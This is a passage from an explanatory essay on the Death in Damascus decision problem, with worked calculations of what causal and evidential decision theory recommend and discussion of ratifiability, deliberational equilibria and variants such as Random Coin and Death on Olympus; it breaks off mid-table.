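# Death in Damascus: the decision problem that makes causal decision theory's advice unstable

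## How to set up the case and calculate what each theory advises

In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities. Death has already made a reliable prediction of where the man will be and is waiting in that city. The more confident the man becomes that he will go to one city, the more reason he has to expect Death there, and the better the other city looks. Philosophers call it decision instability when becoming more confident that you will choose one option makes another look better.

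The case first appeared in print in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), one of the founding statements of causal decision theory (CDT). According to CDT, a person should choose the act he expects to bring about the best results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), he should choose the act that would be the best news. Most of the argument over Death in Damascus concerns CDT, because CDT's advice, unlike EDT's, keeps changing.

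### The story and its conditions

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks startled, then tells the man that he will come for him tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo overnight, but Death comes to his door there the next day. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

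The tale is far older than the philosophical problem. Armendt notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) that W. Somerset Maugham told a version in his play *Sheppey* (1933), that John O'Hara alluded to it in the title of *Appointment in Samarra* (1934), and that versions with other cities go back to the ninth century and probably further.

Told that way, the story is about fate, and the man has nothing to decide. Gibbard and Harper turned it into a decision problem by adding some facts that the man knows before he chooses. Death works from an appointment book that lists a time and a city for each person. The man dies if the book lists the city he is in, and otherwise he lives. The entries are made weeks ahead, based on highly reliable predictions. The man knows he has an entry for tomorrow, but not which city it lists. He would treat his being in Damascus tomorrow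 as strong evidence that the entry is for Damascus, and likewise for Aleppo.

The entry is already written, so nothing the man does tonight can change it. But his choice is still evidence of which city is written down, since whatever leads him to choose one city is presumably what the prediction was based on. In the 1978 version, the predictions are very good but can be wrong, and the man survives if the book lists the wrong city.

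Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, recalls that the paper began as a long discussion with Gibbard one evening in the spring of 1975, when Gibbard was staying at his house during a conference. They discussed a result by the philosopher David Lewis about the probability of "if" sentences, and by the end they had a draft. Harper gives Gibbard most of the credit for the paper and calls the case "Gibbard's". The case is in the published version but not in the draft that circulates free online.

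### Credence, utility and the two formulas

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. To calculate an act's expected utility, that person lists the ways the world might be, multiplies the utility of the act's outcome in each by a credence, and adds the results. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, a free ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected utility of 5.

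EDT and CDT agree that he should pick the act with the highest expected utility. They disagree about which credences belong in the sum. Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state of the world, u(*a*, *s*) for the utility of doing *a* in state *s*, and Σ for adding up over all the states:

EDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)

CDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*s*) × u(*a*, *s*), where the states are ones that the act cannot influence

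In the EDT formula, the man supposes that he does the act and asks how likely each state would then be. He treats the supposition as news and revises his opinions about everything it bears on, including events from weeks ago. In the CDT formula, he uses his current credence in each state, which is the same for every act he compares.

CDT can be formulated in several ways, but the choice between them makes no difference here. Gibbard and Harper's version uses conditionals of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". The book's entry would be the same whether the man stayed or left, so his credence that the entry would be Damascus if he stayed equals his credence that it is Damascus.

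### The one-dollar version

In the original case, the two cities are equally good apart from Death, so EDT gives a tie. A small travel cost breaks the tie, and Armendt points to a 1984 paper by Reed Richter for versions of this kind. The version used here is from *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). The man values his life at $1,000. Staying in Damascus is free, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. Death made his prediction yesterday, must stick to it, and is a perfect predictor. The man knows all of this.

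| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

EDT's advice is easier to calculate. Given that the man stays, Death is certainly in Damascus, so staying is worth 1 × 0 + 0 × 1,000 = 0. Given that he flees, Death is certainly in Aleppo, so fleeing is worth 0 × 999 + 1 × (−1) = −1. EDT therefore recommends staying, because on this calculation he dies either way and fleeing costs a dollar.

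For CDT he needs a plain credence that Death is in Damascus, and the only thing he has to base it on is his opinion of what he himself will do. Since Death is never wrong, the two numbers must match. Suppose he is 0.9 confident that he will stay. Then he is 0.9 confident that Death is in Damascus, and the sums come out as follows:

Stay: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

Flee: 0.9 × 999 + 0.1 × (−1) = 899

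Fleeing wins by a mile. But now suppose he takes that result to heart, starts packing, and drops to 0.1 confident that he will stay:

Stay: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

Flee: 0.1 × 999 + 0.9 × (−1) = 99

Staying now ranks far above leaving. Death's location and the payoffs are the same in both calculations. The ranking reversed only because the man changed his belief about what he will do.

The exact turning point is easy to find. If *d* is his credence that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth 1,000(1 − *d*) and fleeing is worth 1,000*d* − 1. These are equal when *d* = 0.5005. Above that figure CDT favours fleeing, and below it CDT favours staying. (The next section shows why this figure is also a deliberational equilibrium, a resting place for someone who keeps reflecting on his own evaluations.)

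CDT can't avoid the instability by using the states "Death and I are in the same city" and "Death and I are in different cities". If we are in the same city, staying gives 0 and fleeing gives −1. If we are in different cities, staying gives 1,000 and fleeing gives 999. Staying is a dollar better in both states, but this doesn't settle the choice, because CDT needs states that my choice doesn't affect, and my choice affects whether Death and I are in the same city.

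The trick fails because the man can influence whether he and Death are in the same city. Given Death's location, his choice of city determines whether they are. The condition on the CDT formula is meant to rule out such states. EDT needs no such condition because, as Khan (2023) points out in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, the evidential calculation gives the same answer however the states are divided. Here it again gives 0 and −1.

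### Why neither act is ratifiable

An act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as every alternative on the supposition that the chooser has decided on it. The idea comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who wanted people to evaluate their options as they expect to see them after deciding. To test an act, you suppose you have decided on it, update your credences, recalculate the value of each option, and check whether you would want to switch.

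In the one-dollar version, once the man decides on either act, the other has the higher value under CDT. If he has decided to stay, he is certain that Death is in Damascus, so staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth 999. If he has decided to flee, he is certain that Death is in Aleppo, so fleeing is worth −1 and staying is worth 1,000.

Levinstein and Soares point out that a man who follows CDT cannot be certain in advance of what he will do. Suppose he is sure he'll go to Aleppo. Either he stays in Damascus, and so was certain of something false, or he goes, and so takes the option that CDT ranks lower given his credences.

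According to Khan, Gibbard and Harper held that the instability is the correct answer, because neither choice is ratifiable. On that view, the man's wavering is not a defect in the theory. Either choice would give him a reason to regret it, and a theory that firmly recommended one city would obscure this. Wolfgang Schwarz later explained the instability in the same way, and added that the man should seemingly be perfectly undecided.

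This is a reasonable description of the man's predicament, but it doesn't help him decide where to go. He has to be somewhere tomorrow, and declining to choose means staying in Damascus. Levinstein and Soares object more generally that if CDT gives no verdict in such cases, it is not a general theory of rational action.

One could also deny that ratifiability matters so much. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986), using its own payoff table for the case, holds that one of the acts is the rational choice although it is not ratifiable. Harper, a co-author of the case who describes himself as a long-time defender of ratifiability as a constraint on rational choice, wrote in 2022 that later arguments had led him to consider backing off, with reservations. Arithmetic shows that neither act is ratifiable, but not whether that is a reason against doing either of them.

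### How good the prediction has to be

The problem does not depend on the implausible assumption that Death predicts perfectly. Let Death's predictions be right with probability *r*, whichever city the man chooses. Let the man's life have value *V*, and let fleeing reduce the value of the outcome by *c*.

Start with the supposition that he has decided to stay. His credence that Death is in Damascus is then *r*. Staying saves him only if Death got it wrong, so it is worth *V*(1 − *r*). Fleeing would save him if Death got it right, at the price of the journey, so it is worth *Vr* − *c*. He would rather flee when

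*Vr* − *c* > *V*(1 − *r*), which rearranges to *r* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*V*).

Next, suppose he has decided to flee. His credence that Death is in Aleppo is *r*. Fleeing is worth *V*(1 − *r*) − *c* and staying would be worth *Vr*. He would rather stay when

*Vr* > *V*(1 − *r*) − *c*, which rearranges to *r* > 1/2 − *c*/(2*V*).

Any *r* that satisfies the first inequality satisfies the second as well. Neither act is ratifiable, then, exactly when *r* exceeds 1/2 + *c*/(2*V*). With a life worth $1,000 and a journey costing $1, the threshold is 0.5005. Khan uses a table in which survival is worth 10 and flight costs 1, and there the threshold is 0.55. (Armendt mentions that the book might be more reliable about one city than about the other. In that case the accuracy for Damascus goes into the first inequality and the accuracy for Aleppo into the second.)

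With *r* = 0.9 in the one-dollar version, staying is worth 100 and fleeing 899 if the man has decided to stay. If he has decided to flee, staying is worth 900 and fleeing 99. The same four numbers came up earlier, when Death was infallible and the man was unsure what he would do. Here he has made up his mind, and the uncertainty comes from Death's fallibility. Both sources of uncertainty can be combined. If the man is 0.9 confident of staying and Death is right 90 percent of the time, his credence that Death is in Damascus should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Staying is then worth 180 and fleeing 819.

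EDT's advice does not depend on any of this. At *r* = 0.9, staying has a value of 100 under EDT and fleeing has a value of 99, and the gap is one dollar at every level of accuracy.

The predictor need not be supernatural. An acquaintance who guesses right 51 percent of the time is accurate enough to leave the man without a ratifiable act. Raising the cost of the journey can restore stability. If fleeing costs $500, the predictor must be right more than 75 percent of the time for the instability to remain. At $1,000 the threshold reaches 100 percent, which no predictor can exceed, so the instability disappears because staying is at least as good as fleeing wherever Death is.

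Newcomb's problem, the best-known case on which EDT and CDT disagree, is stable in this way. A person may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she foresaw him taking it alone, and nothing if she foresaw him taking both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) works through the case with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. EDT values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. For CDT, let *p* be the credence that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever *p* is. Taking one box is a dominated option, meaning that it does worse than some alternative in every possible state of the world. As the person grows sure that he will take both boxes,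 he also grows sure that the opaque one is empty, but this gives him no reason to change his mind. The man in Damascus has no dominated option, so any news about what he will choose can reverse the ranking.

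## How to carry the deliberation through to a choice

When the man is 0.9 confident that he will stay in Damascus, fleeing to Aleppo looks better, and when he is 0.1 confident, staying looks better. If he jumps between these two levels of confidence, he could keep changing his mind indefinitely. But finding that Aleppo looks better gives him only some reason to expect that he will go there, which doesn't justify dropping from 0.9 to 0.1. If he adjusts his confidence in smaller steps and recalculates after each one, he reaches a point where neither city looks better.

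Brian Skyrms described this process in 1982 and developed it in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). A person first works out the expected utility of each act from her current credences. She then averages those utilities, weighting each by her credence that she will do that act. This average, called her status quo, is how well she currently expects the problem to turn out. She becomes more confident that she will do the acts that beat the average and less confident that she will do the others, adjusts her opinions about the world to match, and starts again. Skyrms says that a rule of this kind seeks the good. Armendt notes that such a rule must also raise the total credence in all the better-than-average acts. Many rules fit this description, and they differ mainly in how fast they change her credences.

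The process ends at a deliberational equilibrium, where another round would change nothing.

### Why the man should keep calculating

The decision theorist James Joyce gave a reason for carrying the deliberation through in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012). His principle of Full Information says that if evidence that bears on what your acts would cause is available for free, you should take it in before you act. Suppose a blackjack player is deciding whether to draw another card without having looked at her face-down card. Even if she works out the odds correctly, she should look first, because looking is free.

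When CDT scores fleeing to Aleppo at 899 and staying in Damascus at 100, the man starts to lean towards Aleppo. He can easily notice this inclination, and it is evidence about where Death is. The scores don't take that evidence into account, so Joyce would not have him act on them yet.

### The calculation, step by step

Joyce's update rule is simple:

new credence in an act = old credence × (utility of the act ÷ average utility)

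The rule multiplies an act's credence by more than 1 if the act's expected utility is above the average. It needs nonnegative utilities, so the lowest one has to become 0. In the one-dollar version, the lowest is −1, for fleeing and dying, so we add 1 to every utility. Staying then gives 1 if Death is in Damascus and 1,001 if he is in Aleppo. Fleeing gives 1,000 if he is in Damascus and 0 if he is in Aleppo.

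Start the man at 0.9 confident of staying, and so 0.9 confident that Death is in Damascus.

Staying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,001 = 101

Fleeing: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900

Average: 0.9 × 101 + 0.1 × 900 = 180.9

New credence in staying: 0.9 × 101 ÷ 180.9 ≈ 0.5025

One round takes him nearly all the way. Repeating the calculation gives the following:

| | Credence in staying | Staying | Fleeing | Average |
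|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 101 | 900 | 180.9 |
| After one round | 0.5025 | 498.5 | 502.5 | 500.5 |
| After two rounds | 0.5005 | 500.5 | 500.5 | 500.5 |

After two rounds the acts tie, to the accuracy shown, and this tie is an equilibrium. Let *p* be his credence in staying. The rule leaves *p* unchanged when staying is worth the average, and if he gives both acts some credence, this happens only when they are worth the same. Staying is worth 1,001 − 1,000*p* and fleeing is worth 1,000*p*, so *p* = 0.5005, the same value at which the ranking of the acts switched in the original calculation. Without the shift of 1, each act is worth $499.50.

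Starting from 0.1, he ends up in the same place, passing through about 0.5003 on the way. He never overshoots, so the wavering disappears. This is partly due to the choice of rule. Armendt notes that rules that move in separate steps may well make a person oscillate, and that they are sure to settle only under further conditions, such as steps that shrink over time. The speed also depends on where Joyce puts the zero of the utility scale. If the lowest utility were 1,000 instead of 0, the first round would take the man from 0.9 only to about 0.84. He would still end up in the same place, since adding the same number to every utility cannot break or create a tie.

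He must not start out certain that he will stay, though, because his credence in fleeing would then be 0, and multiplying 0 by any number leaves it at 0.

### What to do at the tie

The man now knows that both cities look equally good to him. He still has to be in one of them tomorrow.

Joyce permits him to do either. He may also perform a mixed act, which means letting a chance process with fixed odds choose for him. At the equilibrium each city is worth $499.50, so any mixture of the two is worth $499.50 as well. (Whether he would pay for the use of a coin is a different matter, and the next section tests CDT with exactly that offer.)

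The drawback is that the man will regret his choice. Suppose he breaks the tie in favour of Aleppo. As soon as he knows that, he has new evidence that Death is in Aleppo, and he wishes he were staying in Damascus. He could have predicted this regret, and Joyce accepts it. If the man treated the result of his tie-break as more information to take into account, he would have to deliberate again, so the deliberation has to end once he picks.

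In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, a maxim he names after Edith Piaf. He argues that if a friend shares all your opinions and values but has learned something more, you should take her advice even if she doesn't tell you what she has learned. Your later self, he argues, is a friend of this kind, and a man who has settled on Aleppo knows in advance that his later self would advise Damascus.

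Arntzenius's remedy is to require that a rational person be in equilibrium. An ideally rational person would not need to reach it in stages, because he would never have had the wrong credences. If there are several equilibria, he should be in one with at least as much utility as any other. Arntzenius also calls this state a mixed decision, by which he means just having certain credences about what you will do when you finish deliberating. He doesn't mean tossing a coin. People rarely have a suitable chance device, he points out, and someone who did would face a different problem with more options. It follows that decision theory evaluates credences about what you will do and does not evaluate acts, which Arntzenius admits is "odd, to say the least".

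It is odd, and it doesn't advise the man on the one thing he asked about. The argument from the friend is also weaker here than it looks, because she would tell him to switch whichever city he had picked, which gives him no reason to prefer either. Armendt makes much the same point when he agrees with Joyce that no straightforward choice of a city is immune to regret in an unstable problem. Plommer (2015) objects on other grounds in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, arguing that Arntzenius's proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's proposal instead.

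Armendt is more permissive than either, and thinks CDT gives the right advice at every moment, whether or not the man's beliefs have reached equilibrium. If the last camel is leaving and the man is 0.9 confident that Death is in Damascus, he should take it. If he had thought for longer, his beliefs might have been different, and different advice would then have been right. Armendt compares an adviser who wavers for no reason with one who changes his advice because relevant news keeps arriving, and says there is nothing wrong with the second.

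The three positions differ little in practice. Joyce would agree that a person may act early when further deliberation has drawbacks, as it nearly always does. They disagree only about someone who could keep deliberating without any drawback but stops anyway. Armendt also offers a shortcut, since the equilibrium can be very hard to calculate when the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy are not round numbers. A person who recognises this kind of problem already knows that the calculation ends in a tie, which he may break however he likes, so he can "just pick". With more than two options, he may first have to rule out any that would still look worse at the equilibrium.

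### The objection from Murder Lesion

Letting the man go to either city seems harmless when the two are so alike, but in a case from Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), most people feel strongly that one act is wrong. Mary is debating whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She is a trained shot, and if she hits him, things will go very well for her. If she misses, he will find out, and things will go very badly. A brain lesion causes people both to attempt murder and to miss, and most people who shoot have it. Mary is fairly confident that she won't shoot, so she is fairly confident that she doesn't have the lesion and would hit Alfred if she shot.

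Given those beliefs, CDT favours shooting. Egan finds this irrational. If Mary shoots, she very probably has the lesion and will miss, and he holds that nobody should choose an option they confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.

In Joyce's version of the case, 20 percent of people have the lesion, shooting is worth 10 if Mary hits and −30 if she misses, and not shooting is worth 0. If we treat the lesion as settling whether she misses, shooting is initially worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, which is better than not shooting. Seeing this makes her more inclined to shoot, which is evidence that she has the lesion. Full Information requires her to take that evidence into account, so her credence in the lesion rises until it reaches 0.25, where shooting is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−30) = 0, the same as refraining. Above 0.25, refraining would look better, and her credence would drift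 back down.

So on Joyce's account CDT never recommended that Mary shoot. The score of 2 was an intermediate result in her deliberation, and she should not have acted on it. Egan's principle also no longer applies at the equilibrium, because Mary is then 75 percent confident that she would hit, and does not confidently expect the worse outcome from either act.

Armendt replies to Egan without appealing to the equilibrium. He says CDT was right to favour shooting given Mary's initial beliefs, and that it favours refraining once she comes to think she has the lesion. Egan judges the advice that suited her initial beliefs by her later ones. But if Mary now settles on refraining, that is evidence that she lacks the lesion, and shooting looks better again. Armendt thinks the feeling that she must not shoot comes from stopping after one step of the deliberation. Joyce suspects it comes from framing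 and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

These replies work against the charge that CDT requires Mary to shoot. They don't deliver the verdict that Egan wanted, which is that only refraining is rational. A person who still has that intuition after following the calculation to 0.25 has a real disagreement with CDT, and Joyce and Armendt can only try to explain the intuition away. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* answers a version of the same case aimed at its own theory.)

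### Evidentialists and machines that deliberate

An evidentialist could also deliberate in stages. Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that people who know their own beliefs and desires well enough learn nothing further about the world from what they choose. Simon Huttegger built this idea into Skyrms's model. As the person deliberates, her act gradually stops being evidence about the state of the world, and by the end she uses the same probabilities as a causalist. In Newcomb's problem, this always leads her to take both boxes.

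Khan proves that the evidentialist's choice in Death in Damascus can depend on her initial credences. Suppose she has one credence that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and another that he is there if she flees, and reflection brings the two together at their average. Her choice then depends entirely on their initial sum. In Khan's table, where survival is worth 10 and flight costs 1, she stays if the sum is above 0.9 and flees if it is below. In the one-dollar version, the threshold is 0.999. If she thinks Death is equally accurate about both cities, her two credences add up to 1, so she stays, as ordinary EDT recommends. She flees only if she starts out thinking Death is sufficiently more accurate about Damascus than about Aleppo.

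The deliberation would have to take a very particular route to reach agreement with a causalist at the tie. Khan says the causalist's mixed act is to flee with probability 0.474, but with her payoffs and a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, the acts tie at about 0.449. This correction doesn't affect her proof.

Computer scientists have tested reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, on the problem. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), prove that learners which estimate the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which here means randomising between the cities. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value therefore never settles. One that chooses an action more often the higher its estimated value usually found the right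 mixture in an asymmetric version, provided its randomness faded slowly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), report that a program which picks the policy with the best worst-case value behaves optimally in both versions, although it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

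In those experiments Death predicts the odds with which the program chooses each city, but not the result of the draw, so randomising helps.

### When Death foresees how the tie breaks

Death is harder to escape in the one-dollar version because he perfectly predicts where the man will be, and the story has no exception for a man who gets there by breaking a tie. So at the equilibrium, the man can be sure that he is about to die, yet he values each city at $499.50.

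Schwarz argues in *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021) that such cases may have no equilibrium. Schwarz usually recommends indecision in unstable problems, and regards it as a real state of mind with some chance of leading to each act. Skyrms values this state at the average of the acts it might lead to. Suppose dying is worth −10, surviving is worth 0, and there is no travel cost. Being evenly torn between the cities is then worth −5, the same as going to either one, so a man in that state has no reason to leave it.

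But if Death foresees how the man's indecision will resolve, the man is certain to die, and remaining undecided is worth −10. He still has no idea which city Death is in, and deciding outright on Aleppo would not change Death's location, so that decision would give him an even chance of surviving. It is worth −5, so he should stop being undecided. Once he decides on Aleppo, however, Damascus looks better.

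In this version the man loses nothing by being undecided, since Death catches him whatever he does. Schwarz therefore changes the numbers so that Death is right 100 percent of the time about people who act out of indecision, but 60 percent of the time about people who make a straight choice. The man would now be foolish to remain undecided, because he would certainly die, whereas a straight choice gives him a 40 percent chance of survival. Yet whichever city he chooses, he will think that the other would have given him a 60 percent chance.

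Schwarz is not sure what the man should do, and lists several possible answers. The man may be in a rational dilemma, where he does wrong whatever he does. Decision theory may give no answer where there is no equilibrium, or it may be indeterminate which acts are permissible. Or there might be a back-up rule for choosing among unratifiable acts. Schwarz is tempted to think that the man should make a straight choice and not mind which. 40 percent is better than nothing, and the complaint against Aleppo would apply equally to Damascus, so it can't count against one in particular.

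But that thought also seems to apply where there is an equilibrium. In another of Schwarz's cases, the predictor is Dionysos, and the man can also go to Homs, where a different god will torture him. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be waiting in the city he predicted with a somewhat unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in the other two cities.

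| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable act, because a man who has decided on it expects the gas, and torture is better than the gas. But Homs also seems a crazy place to go. Schwarz thinks a causalist could defend going there as causalists defend taking both boxes. Schwarz also sees a case for first choosing "Aleppo or Damascus" as a package, which is ratifiable, and then picking one of the two cities.

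The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, commenting on the post, would also avoid Homs, but for a different reason. He judges an option by how much better it makes things than the alternatives would have. A man who goes to Homs expects to be 5 units better off than if he had gone elsewhere, while a man who goes to Aleppo or Damascus expects to be 9 units better off than if he had gone to Homs. If the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, the expected advantage of going to Homs would be 10 units, and Gallow would choose Homs.

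Gallow also disputes that the equilibrium is missing. If indecision is added to the original problem as a third option, worth −10 wherever Death is, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some equilibrium exists. In this case, the equilibrium gives no credence to indecision and half to each city. But a man with half his credence on each city is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid the same state of mind. Gallow concludes that causalists who deliberate in this way should not count indecision among the options.

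Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't an option, but replies that a theory can still give it as an answer, and must then account for its drawbacks. Treating indecision as just a set of credences, as Arntzenius does, doesn't help either. Suppose Death has a sister who strikes down anyone who ends his deliberation unsure of what he will do. Arntzenius had considered similar predictors, who react to whether a person is certain, and set them aside because the laws of physics are plausibly continuous and would not allow so sharp a cut-off. But the sister could become gradually more likely to strike as the man's uncertainty grows. The equilibrium would then exist, exactly where the theorem puts it, and he would still be better off choosing either city outright than deliberating his way to the equilibrium.

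## How to test causal decision theory by adding an option

In the one-dollar version, the man dies whatever he does, so following CDT can cost him at most the dollar for the journey. For a clearer test, CDT's critics add a third option that seems plainly better than going to either city, then calculate whether CDT recommends it.

### A coin that Death cannot predict

Arif Ahmed proposed a test of this kind in *Dicing with Death* (2014). In the version from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, called Random Coin, travel to Aleppo is free, and Rhinehart offers to sell the man a coin for $1. If the man buys it, he tosses it to choose his destination. Death can predict whether the man will buy the coin, but can only guess how it will land. If the man doesn't buy it, Death predicts perfectly where he will be.

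A man who buys the coin has an even chance of living, and a man who doesn't is certain to die. EDT therefore values buying the coin at 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499 and each city at 0. It recommends buying at any price below $500.

For CDT, let *d* again be his credence that Death is in Damascus:

Stay: 1,000(1 − *d*)

Flee: 1,000*d*

Coin: 0.5 × 1,000(1 − *d*) + 0.5 × 1,000*d* − 1 = 499

The values of the two cities add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is always worth 500 or more. The coin is worth their average, 500, minus its price, so CDT recommends refusing it even if it costs only a cent. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out Ahmed's original proof, which holds for any credences the man might have, so changing his credences through deliberation can't lead CDT to recommend the coin.

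Tossing a coin in his head wouldn't help the man, because Levinstein and Soares assume that Death can foresee a mental coin toss. They call such a coin pseudo-random, since Death can find a pattern in it but the man can't. He has to buy Rhinehart's coin to get a toss that Death can't foresee.

Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causalists would refuse to buy the coin. But they concede in a note that the case counts only against CDT as Joyce and Arntzenius develop it, and some other version might recommend buying.

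### What Death can and cannot foresee

Schwarz replied to Ahmed in a post that is also called *Dicing with death*. To a man who has deliberated to a tie, the way it breaks looks random. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee how this indecision resolves but not how the coin lands. Schwarz works through all four combinations. With a life worth $1,000 and a coin that costs $1, the average scores are:

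| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the indecision | 500 | 499 |
| Only the coin | 500 | 0 |
| Only the indecision | 0 | 499 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

These scores assume that CDT leaves the man undecided between the cities. When Death can't foresee how that indecision resolves, the man has an even chance of survival without paying anything. EDT does worse in both of those cases. In one, it has him pay for a coin he doesn't need, and in the other, where the coin is useless, it permits him to choose Aleppo, where Death is waiting.

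But EDT loses only if indecision is left off the list of options. If the man had that option and knew that Death couldn't foresee the result, EDT would also recommend remaining undecided, because that would be the best news available.

CDT seems to do worse only in Random Coin, and Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision in that case. As before, a man whose indecision Death can foresee has reason to choose a city outright, but once he has chosen one, the other looks better. Buying the coin isn't stable either, because if he is sure that he will buy it, Death is equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to Aleppo is worth a dollar more than tossing the coin. The problem therefore has no deliberational equilibrium.

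Schwarz then supposes that the man must give up his arms to buy the coin. If the man is fairly sure he will buy it, he should think that going straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of survival and let him keep his arms, so buying the coin no longer looks obviously right. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they can see that neither city is a rational choice and assume that some option must be. If no option is rational, the objections to choosing either city are not reasons to buy the coin.

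I doubt this would persuade many people who wanted to buy the coin at $1. People do agree to lose a limb to avoid dying. And if the man went straight to Aleppo, Death would have foreseen it and would be there. A causalist thinks this fact about the prediction shouldn't count, but the two sides already disagreed about that when the coin cost $1.

The back-up rule Schwarz considers here would rank states by how good each looks to someone in it. Buying the coin then comes first at 499, while indecision and a firm decision for either city are each worth 0. CDT with this rule would recommend buying the coin, as Levinstein and Soares allowed some version might. It would also recommend that the man give up his arms, as long as he prefers an even chance of living without them to certain death.

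### Defending the refusal

Lu argues that refusing the coin is correct. Death can't predict how a coin would break the tie between the cities, so Lu first asks how Death could predict the way the man would break it himself. If Death extrapolates from the man's past behaviour, he has no relevant data, because meeting Death is a singular event. A man who had met Death before would probably be dead, and one who had survived many such meetings would have no reason to think Death a good predictor. If Death instead simulates the man's reasoning, the simulation would reach the same tie and stop there, since nothing in that reasoning settles which city the man picks.

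The argument about simulation is incomplete, because a choice can seem random to the person who makes it and still have causes in his brain, which a sufficiently detailed simulation would include. For example, he might stay if the digits of his phone number add up to an even number. He wouldn't know the result until he added them up, but Death could work it out in advance.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper who saves 99 percent of penalties watches the kicker's small movements to tell which way the ball will go. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction at the last moment and leaves a small scar on the hand. Using the gadget is clearly sensible, and CDT recommends it, because the kicker's movements then no longer help the goalkeeper. In the second, the goalkeeper is just as good but makes his prediction when the kicker walks onto the pitch, and then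 closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would now achieve nothing except the scar, and that people who want to buy Rhinehart's coin are wrongly picturing a goalkeeper with his eyes open.

That may explain how some people come to favour the coin. But if the goalkeeper's record still holds when his eyes are closed, kickers who use the gadget score about half the time, and those who don't score about once in a hundred tries. Anyone who would buy the coin after thinking about such a record will also use the gadget. Lu accepts that causalists fare badly if the case is coherent and they have no free way to randomise, but blames their situation.

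Another possible defence is that people who want the safer-looking option are averse to risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, applies this defence to the Frustrater, a case from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*. A person may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in B if he expected her to take A, $100 in A if he expected her to take B, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope. Ordinary CDT never recommends it, because the expected values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more.

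Solomon replaces ordinary expected utility with a formula from the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. In the example, a chance *p* of doing better counts as *p*². If the person is 50 percent confident that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, and 25 percent confident of each box, then each box is worth (0.75² + 0.25²) × 50 = 31.25, so she takes the $40 envelope. A causalist who thinks such caution is irrational can instead use it to explain why people mistakenly favour the envelope.

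Solomon points out that this doesn't work for Random Coin, because the worst outcome is death whichever option the man takes. Setting the fee aside, Solomon suggests that the man should be indifferent to tossing the coin. If he was going to Aleppo, tossing lowers his chance of dying from 1 to 0.5 if Death is there, and raises it from 0 to 0.5 if Death is in Damascus. These changes cancel out only if he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. He thinks so at the tie, but once he knows he is going to Aleppo, he should be nearly certain that Death is there, and tossing the coin then looks much better than going.

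### Death on Olympus

Since some version of CDT might buy the coin, *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds a case meant to be a problem for every standard version. The man can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death is somewhere else, the man lives forever, which he values at $1,000. If he dies on Olympus, he talks to the gods afterwards, which he values at $1,501. After the fee, dying on Olympus is worth $1,501 − $1,001 = $500, and surviving there is worth $1,000 − $1,001 = −$1.

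| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

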